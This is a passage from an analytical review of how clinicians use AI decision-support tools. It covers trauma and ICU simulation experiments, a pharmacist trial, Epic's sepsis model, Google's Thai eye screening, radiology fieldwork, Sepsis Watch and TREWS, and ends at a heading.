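Nine emergency physicians then sketched displays and commented on the researchers' drawings. They wanted to see abnormal findings and changes over time at a glance, with as little else as possible. They also wanted clear advice that left them free to disagree. One said that a label such as "medium risk" would only prompt the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation that the hospital had on record.

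The researchers chose two displays. One was an information synthesis, which gathered the patient's findings in one place and marked the abnormal ones but gave no advice. The other added a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems, all but one of them doctors, then judged 12 simulated cases based on real children. In each case, a recorded voice reported how the injury had happened, the vital signs and the examination results. This lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and a countdown then gave the clinicians 30 seconds more. Findings appeared on the display as the voice reported them, but the recommendations appeared only at the end. Each clinician had three cases without AI, three with the synthesis and six with the synthesis and recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and made 3 of its 12 recommendations wrong.

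The table separates final answers clinicians chose while the voice was still speaking from those they chose afterwards. The last row compares the odds of a correct decision with those without AI (95 per cent intervals in brackets).

| | No AI | Synthesis | Synthesis and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, if chosen during the report | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, if chosen after the report | 55% | 65% | 68% |
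| Odds ratio | – | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Without AI, the clinicians did little better than chance on these yes-or-no decisions because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. Only the synthesis with recommendations beat no AI by a statistically significant margin. The two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the result doesn't establish that the recommendations were the useful part. The synthesis alone could still be useful, since its interval includes a sizeable benefit.

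The timing of the answers gives more reason to doubt how much the recommendations affected decisions. Clinicians gave about half of their first answers before the voice had reported any examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to have a recommendation, they answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. Clinicians corrected 15 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation and changed two answers to match a wrong one. These changes gave a net gain of about 3 percentage points, much less than the gap in the table. In roughly 50 other decisions, clinicians first answered after seeing the recommendation, which may have added a little more.

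Of the answers that clinicians had settled during the report, 64 per cent were correct in cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in cases with the synthesis alone. This gap is harder to explain because the two displays were still identical at that point. Some of it, though probably only a small part, arises because an answer that a clinician later corrected no longer counts in that row. The rest is most likely due to chance or a difference between the cases.

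Underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance. When clinicians who had answered wrongly then saw a correct recommendation, their answer stayed wrong 51 times and changed 15 times. This is consistent with anchoring, since they decided before seeing the advice. It also means the clinicians did worse than the simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time.

Showing the recommendation earlier would give the AI fewer findings to base it on. In a real emergency, the system receives most information at the same time as the team or later, so it can't prepare advice in advance as an X-ray reader can. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a system could instead show the team how likely a pending scan is to change the recommendation and how long the scan will take.

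Neither display significantly slowed the clinicians down, as the time they took to give a first or final answer did not differ significantly among the three conditions. This is encouraging, although the recorded voice set much of the pace. The time limit also seems to have been comfortable for most clinicians, who ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions. Everyone had the same kind of limit, so the experiment measures the effect of advice under a time limit but not the effect of the limit itself.

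The effect of an explanation also remains unknown, because no group saw recommendations without the synthesis. The synthesis could work as an explanation on the combined display, and several physicians in the design interviews thought of it as a way to see the basis for a recommendation.

Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think", which is the purpose of cognitive forcing. A surgeon found it "discomfiting" to be contradicted. Far fewer clinicians had concerns about the synthesis, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". That confidence is risky, because a list of findings also steers attention. If the display marks a normal blood pressure and leaves out a scan that nobody has done yet, the child may look safer than she is.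 The researchers propose that the display also show what is missing.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 doctors, without a time limit, in a realistic intensive care room they built at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor. The doctor then saw the doses that a supposed AI system recommended, along with four explanations, and could revise the prescription.

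The system recommended dangerously high or low doses for two of the six patients. The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically. Their answers distinguish doctors who merely disagreed with the advice from those who thought it was dangerous.

| After seeing the advice | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
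| Would stop the system | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

Doctors stopped the unsafe advice or asked for help 92 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract compares this with 29 per cent for safe advice, but that figure leaves out requests for help. Without those requests, doctors stopped unsafe advice 83 per cent of the time and safe advice 29 per cent of the time. Even with this smaller gap, they distinguished unsafe from safe advice far better than clinicians in most of the image experiments did.

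The task made unsafe advice easier to reject. The researchers chose extreme doses so that most specialists would recognise them as wrong, and a dose only a third too high would presumably get past more doctors. The doctors had also prescribed their own dose before seeing the AI's, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. The 29 per cent who would have stopped safe advice are a sign of underreliance, although there is no agreed correct dose in sepsis and some of them may have had good reasons.

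Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83 per cent. (These figures can't both be right if the overall rate is 83 per cent, but the gap between the groups is small either way.) They differed more clearly in how often they asked for help, with juniors asking 70 per cent of the time and seniors 28 per cent. With those requests included, juniors stopped or referred 94 per cent of the unsafe advice. On a night shift, that protection depends on whether they can reach a senior colleague.

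The study also tested pressure from a colleague. After one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted advice they had intended to stop. These numbers are too small to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, but vignette experiments rarely include colleagues.

All 38 doctors saw explanations with every recommendation, so we can't tell from their decisions whether the explanations helped. Eye tracking, which worked for 19 of the doctors, provides indirect evidence. Nagendran and colleagues counted an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. If doctors used the explanations to work out what was wrong, they should have looked at those more too. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75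 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that explanations did not appear to protect the doctors from unsafe advice, but acknowledge that the study lacked the power to detect a difference. Fixations also rose more evenly than that conclusion suggests, by 37 per cent for the whole screen and 25 per cent for the explanations. If 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, then explanations account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third, although the researchers attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

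The explanations could hardly have exposed the errors, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The study is therefore a weak test of whether a good explanation can reveal a bad dose. It is better evidence that doctors spot an extreme dose by comparing it with what they would have given. The doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

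The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They blinked 24 times a minute while looking at the AI material, compared with 12 while looking at the patient, the chart and the monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the AI screen less intently than the clinical information.

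### Pharmacists and a histogram

The Imperial doctors had more than five minutes for each patient. Pharmacists who check filled bottles make a decision every few seconds, which leaves them much less time to read an explanation. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a photograph of the right drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without.

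Half the pharmacists saw only a verdict, which stated whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind the verdict. Of these studies, only this one varied the information shown with the advice while keeping the advice the same. Its 100 bottles included far more errors than pharmacists would see in a real pharmacy. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision in each situation.

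| Bottle and advice | Bottles | No help | Bare verdict | Verdict and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

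Lester and colleagues favour the histogram as a safeguard against advice to accept the wrong pills, the most dangerous kind of error, but the evidence for this is a difference of two decisions. Only two bottles came with such advice and 15 pharmacists saw each display, so each percentage in that row comes from 30 decisions. Pharmacists got 25 of them right with the histogram and 23 with the bare verdict.

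The histogram did better in the first row, where it helped pharmacists catch more of the wrong pills that the AI had also caught. But it also made them reject more correctly filled bottles that the AI had rightly approved. Those bottles are the most common, so overall accuracy was slightly higher with the bare verdict. The researchers suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious, which would explain both results. Greater caution doesn't explain the fourth row, where pharmacists with the histogram were more willing to accept a bottle that the AI had wrongly rejected.

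In all four situations, pharmacists who saw the histogram decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those who saw only the AI's verdict. When the AI rightly rejected a bottle, for example, they took 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3. They were also faster than pharmacists without help in three of the four situations. However, the pharmacists who saw the histogram were on average seven years younger than the others (36 against 43), and younger people tend to react faster. The bottles without AI help also came from a different set of photographs. The trial therefore shows that a small chart need not slow people down, but it does not show that the chart speeds them up. The paper does not mention a time limit, so the short decision times reflect the task itself rather than time pressure.

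Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how rare wrong pills are. The average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. If 1.5 per cent of the bottles contain the wrong pills, the AI is always right, and pharmacists react as they did in the trial, the histogram would lead them to reject about 60 more correctly filled bottles a week than the bare verdict would. They would also catch about four more wrong ones every five weeks.

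## Field studies: usability failures in routine use

Pharmacists at work may react differently, because experiments usually leave out workplace conditions such as a slow internet connection, a badly lit room or thirty other alerts in the same shift. Researchers have documented several systems that had problems under such conditions, and better explanations would often not have solved those problems.

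### Too many alerts: the Epic sepsis model

When the University of Michigan published *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic Systems' electronic record software. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates a sepsis score for every patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, counting an alert whenever the score reached 6.

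| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

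The last row matters most to a nurse. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged. The alert is meant for patients who have sepsis and are not getting timely treatment, but only one in 38 flagged patients was in that situation.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the university that the developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can look accurate because it detects that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but its alert then arrives after the doctor has acted. The researchers got the lower figure by using a different definition of sepsis and excluding scores generated after a clinician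 had intervened.

Attribution bars would not have helped the nurse much here. A bar showing that antibiotics had raised the score would have let her dismiss the alert faster, but she would still have had to open it. The same bar would have been more useful to the hospital before it installed the model, because it would have shown that the score depended partly on what doctors had already done.

Clinicians who receive many false alerts may start to ignore the true ones too, which is known as alert fatigue. Wong, Otles and colleagues inferred this risk from the number of alerts and did not observe how nurses responded. More direct evidence comes from the University of Michigan, which paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*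 notes that the model may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed, but that even accurate alerts can disrupt work when staff are overstretched.

### The second version

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, over periods of two to about 17 months. To compare the sites, they chose a cut-off score for each that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

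| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each correct one, if sepsis must follow within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Based on these figures, it would flag about 19 per cent of visits at Michigan, nearly the same share as in the 2021 study, but would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases instead of 33 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. At MetroHealth, the new version would flag only about 5 per cent of visits.

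The 60 per cent figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share caught to about 42 per cent.

The number of false alerts depends heavily on how researchers count them. In the third row of the table, each patient counts once. In the fourth, every 15-minute score above the threshold counts as an alert, and it is correct only if sepsis follows within 12 hours. If a patient's score crosses the threshold at 08:00 and stays above it until she develops sepsis at 22:00, the first method counts one correct alert with 14 hours' warning. The second counts the eight scores before 10:00 as false alerts,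 although they gave the earliest warning.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the same version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when measured by hospital stay and 0.62 when measured by individual prediction. Measured by prediction, it gave roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The method of counting probably also explains why *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports about 109 alerts per true case for the original model in Michigan, while the university's own figure is eight patients per true case.

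The number of alerts a nurse sees depends on how the hospital handles repeated alerts. Without any limit, the patient in the example would set off 56 alerts before she developed sepsis. If each alert silenced further alerts for eight hours, she would set off two. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this kind of silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts, but they point out that it cannot make the remaining ones more accurate.

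One problem with the second version is that it isn't transparent enough. A score of 20 is above the 60 per cent threshold at Michigan but far below it at Emory, so a nurse who changes hospitals can't rely on her sense of what a high score is. Showing the local threshold beside the score would solve this and add only a few words to the display.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high because the study used orders for cultures and antibiotics to decide who had sepsis, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

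### A tool that did not fit the clinic

Google's eye-screening system detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. The system had much better accuracy, and nurses were looking forward to it. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

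For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics, which they visited regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Before the system arrived, nurses typically collected normal-looking eye photographs for several weeks, emailed them in a batch and waited another one to two weeks for the results. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but could not judge how severe the disease was. The system could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 per cent.

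The system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph too poor to grade safely. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

The share of patients affected could be higher than the share of photographs rejected. Suppose each patient has one photograph of each eye and the system rejects 20 per cent of photographs. If both of a patient's photographs were always rejected together, 20 per cent of patients would have a rejection. If rejections were independent, 36 per cent of patients would have at least one (1 − 0.8²).

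Rejecting a blurred photograph was a reasonable precaution, since blur can hide disease. The harm came from the study's procedure, which then sent the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take more time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

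Slow internet connections also delayed screening. The software ran on remote computers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At two images per patient, uploads for 24 patients would take 48 to 72 minutes, so a clinic that photographed 24 people an hour could fall behind even if nothing went wrong. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, with people waiting since six in the morning. Uploads alone would take much less than those 12 minutes per patient, so outages and repeated photographs probably contributed.

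An explanation of the diagnosis would not have helped with either problem. A message such as "too dark at the lower edge" might have helped a nurse retake a photograph, but it would not have changed the room or the queue. The researchers instead changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside patient records and referred patients only when necessary.

Accuracy studies can easily miss failures of this kind. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found that the system was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. That figure does not measure how long patients waited or how far they had to travel.

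When the system worked, though, nurses could identify a patient with the disease immediately and refer her sooner. Some hoped its results would help them convince doctors of their own assessments. One said of the doctors, "They don't believe us." An explanation might well help here, because a nurse could point to the damaged blood vessel instead of asking the doctor to trust her or the software.

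Google later held design workshops with nurses and specialists at future sites. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the tool has screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide and lists as a myth the idea that AI fits easily into existing workflows.

### Advice without reasons

Radiologists at a large American teaching hospital had fast computers and good images, but their AI tools gave results without reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of fieldwork there, starting in January 2019. The researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Many of the radiologists were teaching trainees, so they often explained their thinking aloud.

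In all three departments, radiologists formed their own judgement before they looked at the AI's result, and in most cases the two differed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | Age in years and months |
| Radiologists' main doubt | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether an abnormality was malignant | Little doubt |
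| Evidence for checking the result | Thin slices through the chest, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, patient's history | One hand X-ray and a textbook |
| Effect on the diagnosis | Often changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small spots that may be cancer and look much like blood vessels in cross-section. When the software circled a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another put a case aside when the AI results failed to load, and reluctantly finished it after she learned the service was down.

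The breast radiologists could also zoom in and look at earlier images, but they usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. Each assessed over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes per case on average. The software often marked harmless scars or calcium deposits that the radiologists had already considered, and one radiologist called it "just another step for me to do".

From the radiologists' point of view, the result could also add work but almost never save any. An area newly marked by the software gave them something else to investigate, but they could not skip a biopsy of an area that worried them just because the software had not marked it.

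The bone-age radiologists judge how mature a child's skeleton is by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. The software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than the pictures allow. One radiologist estimated that a boy's bone age was between 8 and 9, then saw that the software put it close to 10. She looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her own answer.

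Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' checks "AI interrogation practices". They suggest that radiologists are more likely to make these checks if the AI reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if their other equipment gives them plenty to examine. This account is sensible, but the table suggests a simpler reason, which is that the chest software helped with the question its users were most unsure about. The breast radiologists had more trouble deciding whether an abnormality was malignant than finding it, and a mark on the image did little to help them decide.

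Ease of checking matters too. None of the tools gave reasons, but a circle on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, and she can see for herself whether a nodule is there. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from what they can verify. But to check a bone age of 11 years 8 months, the radiologist has to repeat the whole assessment, and she cannot confirm the extra months with her method.

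Bone age is therefore the clearest failure of transparency among these examples. The radiologists wanted to know whether the software was using the finger bones, to which they gave the most weight, or the wrist. Researchers already knew how to produce heat maps for the underlying algorithm, but the hospital's version did not include them. Although heat maps have a poor record of revealing errors, one could have answered that question, but it would not have explained the eight months.

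A leader of AI research at the hospital believed that users needed no explanation as long as a tool performed well. But two departments rarely used the tools' results, even though published studies had reported strong performance for all three tools. Explanations alone might not have changed this, because the breast radiologists would still have had less than three minutes per patient to read them.

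Lebovitz and colleagues could not follow patients long enough to learn who had been right, so nobody knows which department made the best use of its AI. In one breast case, a radiologist recalled a woman for more images because of a spot the software had not marked, and a colleague later judged the spot benign. Trusting the software might have spared the woman a visit, but in another case it might have delayed a cancer diagnosis.

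### What usage logs can show

Radiologists in all three departments displayed the AI's results, so a software log would have recorded similar use. Only an observer could tell that the radiologists in two of the departments mostly disregarded those results.

The same problem affects logs of explanation panels. A log can record how often a nurse opens the attribution bars and how long they stay on the screen, but not whether she reads them. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (2026), a study of software for reviewing patients' records, reports how long each view was open, such as 2 minutes 38 seconds for a medication list, but notes that a physician might have been reading, writing or thinking during that time.

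A low opening rate is also ambiguous. If nurses open the bars for 5 per cent of sepsis alerts, they may find the score clear enough, already know what the bars will show, or have given up on the alerts. To tell which, the hospital would need to know what the nurses did next and what happened to the patients, and it would help to ask some of the nurses.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) is a long-term case study of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement. The clinicians relied on a graph that showed a separate risk prediction for every five-second window. The developers had assumed that clinicians would need a method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, and one person involved was surprised that they "didn't demand detailed explanations".

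The graph shows whether a high overall risk comes from nearly every window or from a few unusual moments, but it gives no reasons for the estimate. The clinicians and the system broadly agreed on most infants. For one infant, the system estimated a 76 per cent risk, with most windows above the 35 per cent cut-off, but the clinicians considered the prediction and concluded that the risk was low. This is good evidence that the graph did not make them defer automatically, though one infant cannot show how often they would be right to disagree.

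Several of these clinicians felt personally responsible for whether the system's predictions were correct. A night nurse who had no part in developing a system may feel differently and may need more help understanding its output.

### Why observation leaves the cause uncertain

Observers can see that a display failed, and often where, but it is much harder to tell what would have happened with a different one. The three radiology departments differed in software, images, workload and type of diagnosis. Any of these differences could explain why only the chest radiologists used the results, and three departments are far too few to separate their effects. The Thai study had no comparison clinic without the system, so we can't calculate how much of the waiting the system caused.

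Comparing decisions with and without an explanation can be misleading if clinicians choose when to open it. In an invented example, nurses respond to 800 alerts that are easy to judge and 200 that are hard. They decide correctly for 95 per cent of the easy alerts and 70 per cent of the hard ones, whether or not they open the explanation panel.

| | Easy alerts | Hard alerts | Correct decisions overall |
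|---|---|---|---|
| Panel opened | 80 | 100 | 81% |
| Panel not opened | 720 | 100 | 92% |

The panel appears to lower accuracy by 11 points because nurses open it mainly for the hard alerts. Conversely, if the most careful nurses open the panel most often, it may seem to improve decisions they would have got right anyway.

Hospitals can avoid this by randomizing which alerts or wards get the panel. Observation is still valuable before such a trial, because testing explanations in the Thai clinics would have been pointless while patients were waiting for images to upload.

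### Which failures more explanation could mend

Some alerts fail even when clinicians read and understand them. One breast radiologist complained that the software marked an area but left her to work out what to do about it. A sepsis alert can also leave the next step unclear, and it may reach only a nurse who cannot prescribe antibiotics.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes Stanford Hospital's alert for patients who are getting worse. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the patient's nurse and physician both receive the alert, with instructions to meet briefly and go through a checklist. In an earlier validation, only about 20 per cent of alerts at this threshold were correct. The design doesn't reduce false alerts, but staff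 know who should respond and how.

A short explanation could keep clinicians from misreading a sudden change in a score. Epic's sepsis score is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so it could jump when the laboratory result arrives even if the patient's condition has not changed. A nurse who sees only the new number may think the patient has deteriorated.

The table sorts these failures by whether more explanation would help. The last two examples are hypothetical.

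| Failure | Example | Is it a failure of transparency? | What could mend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Epic's model, with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one | No | A more accurate model; silencing repeats; no alerts for patients already on treatment |
| Place in workflow | Thai clinics, where a rejected photograph meant another appointment | No | Specialist review of rejected images; faster processing |
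| Extra clicks | Breast radiologists opening unhelpful results for every patient | No, and a longer explanation could make it worse | Fewer steps; results only where they could change the decision |
| Result with no reasons | A bone age of 11 years 8 months | Yes | Showing which bones the estimate depends on |
| Unclear next action | A mark on a mammogram with no advice about what to do | Partly: reasons may help, but they are not instructions | A recommended action or checklist |
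| Unexplained change in score | A sepsis score that jumps when a blood count arrives | Yes | A line that names the new result and its time |
| Wrong recipient | A sepsis alert that reaches only a nurse who cannot prescribe | No | Sending it to the nurse and the physician |

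## Deployment studies: outcomes of different display choices

A few hospitals and clinics have chosen how much an AI system shows their staff, then measured how staff used it. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, gives no reasons for its predictions. TREWS, at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, uses a star to mark the readings that mattered most. AI Consult, in clinics in Kenya, gives written reasons but interrupts clinicians only for serious problems.

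### Sepsis Watch: a nurse on the phone

Duke's earlier warning system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe the replacement they helped to build.

Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Emergency department patients above 60 per cent appear in red on a tablet. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the tablet, which the doctors never see, and phones the doctor in charge of each high-risk patient. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks it on the tablet until it is complete. Only about one in five high-risk predictions is right, so most of these calls should end with the doctor deciding against treatment.

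The screen shows clinical information that staff asked for, but not how the model reached its score. The developers thought that users could not reliably follow such a complicated network. They also pointed out that experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and that American rules call for the same treatment whatever the cause. Their most convincing reason was that clinicians believed poor follow-up harmed patients more than missed diagnoses did. Most of the software therefore tracks treatment steps, such as repeat blood tests, which an explanation of the score would not remind staff to do.

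The team explained the model as a whole rather than each prediction. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label, gives the model's purpose and accuracy, warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that the model provides no rationale for high scores. The team trained nurses individually during the first two weeks and presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings.

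Doctors still wanted reasons. The nurses expected questions, so they began reading each patient's record before they phoned, a step the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't. In practice, the nurses prepared that explanation by hand. It could be better than attribution bars because the nurses could mention facts the model didn't use, but it took a specialist nurse's time. A ward nurse with seven other patients could not do the same for every alert.

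The evidence comes from 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist, along with the developers' own experience. The researchers did not run a randomised comparison or report patient outcomes. The case shows that a hospital can put a model into daily use without explanations if it pays for training and a nurse, but leaves open whether explanations would have helped.

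### TREWS: stars beside the important readings

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, places an icon in the doctor's patient list instead of opening a pop-up. The icon leads to a page with the readings the model used, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and the patient's treatment status. Stars mark the most important readings. The doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives.

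To choose which values to star, the software replaces each one with the average for all patients and records how far the predicted risk moves. For the ward patient, suppose an average lactate would lower the risk from 0.38 to 0.20, an average heart rate to 0.26 and an average age to 0.32. Lactate and heart rate might then get stars. The doctor doesn't see these numbers, so can't misread them as percentage points, but also can't tell from a star whether the value raised or lowered the risk.

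*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examined 469,419 hospital visits between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS flagged 7 per cent of the visits and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 per cent of alerts, and on 73 per cent within three hours, although the software did not force them to respond. By comparison, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

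The researchers also classified every patient afterwards, using the medical records. Their figures make it possible to compare the two sets of judgements.

| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | Sepsis, by the researchers' criteria | No sepsis, by those criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician did not confirm it | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71 per cent of the alerts for patients who met the criteria for sepsis and about 25 per cent of the others, so they were not accepting alerts automatically. But about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of these confirmations may have resulted from overreliance and led to unnecessary antibiotics, though Henry and colleagues had no way of measuring unnecessary prescriptions. Others may have identified real cases that the criteria missed,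 since sepsis has no agreed definition.

Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a companion study by Adams and colleagues that linked confirmation within three hours to a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.1).

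These differences don't measure the effect of TREWS, because every patient in the antibiotic comparison had an alert and every clinician had access to the same page. The comparison was between clinicians' responses, which were not randomised. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, and might have ordered them just as quickly without it. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, but a doctor at the bedside also notices things that never reach the record. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the stars, because no clinician had a version without them.

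Interviews give a better idea of how much the stars mattered. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues spoke to 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked readings against fixed limits, but they did not consider their limited understanding an obstacle. They had little time to explore features such as the importance of each reading, and their trust came mainly from using the system, colleagues' recommendations and studies of its accuracy.

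The system may also have needed less explanation because of when it raised the alert. At this hospital, it alerted doctors only after a sign that an organ was failing, so they had something to check at the bedside. However, all 20 clinicians interviewed were describing their own motives, and two of the researchers are entitled to income from a company that licenses the technology.

TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data, its definition of sepsis, its number of alerts and the support that staff received. The commentary on the two systems names early involvement of clinicians as a major reason for the success of TREWS. That is plausible, but the systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause.

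### AI Consult: interrupting only for serious problems

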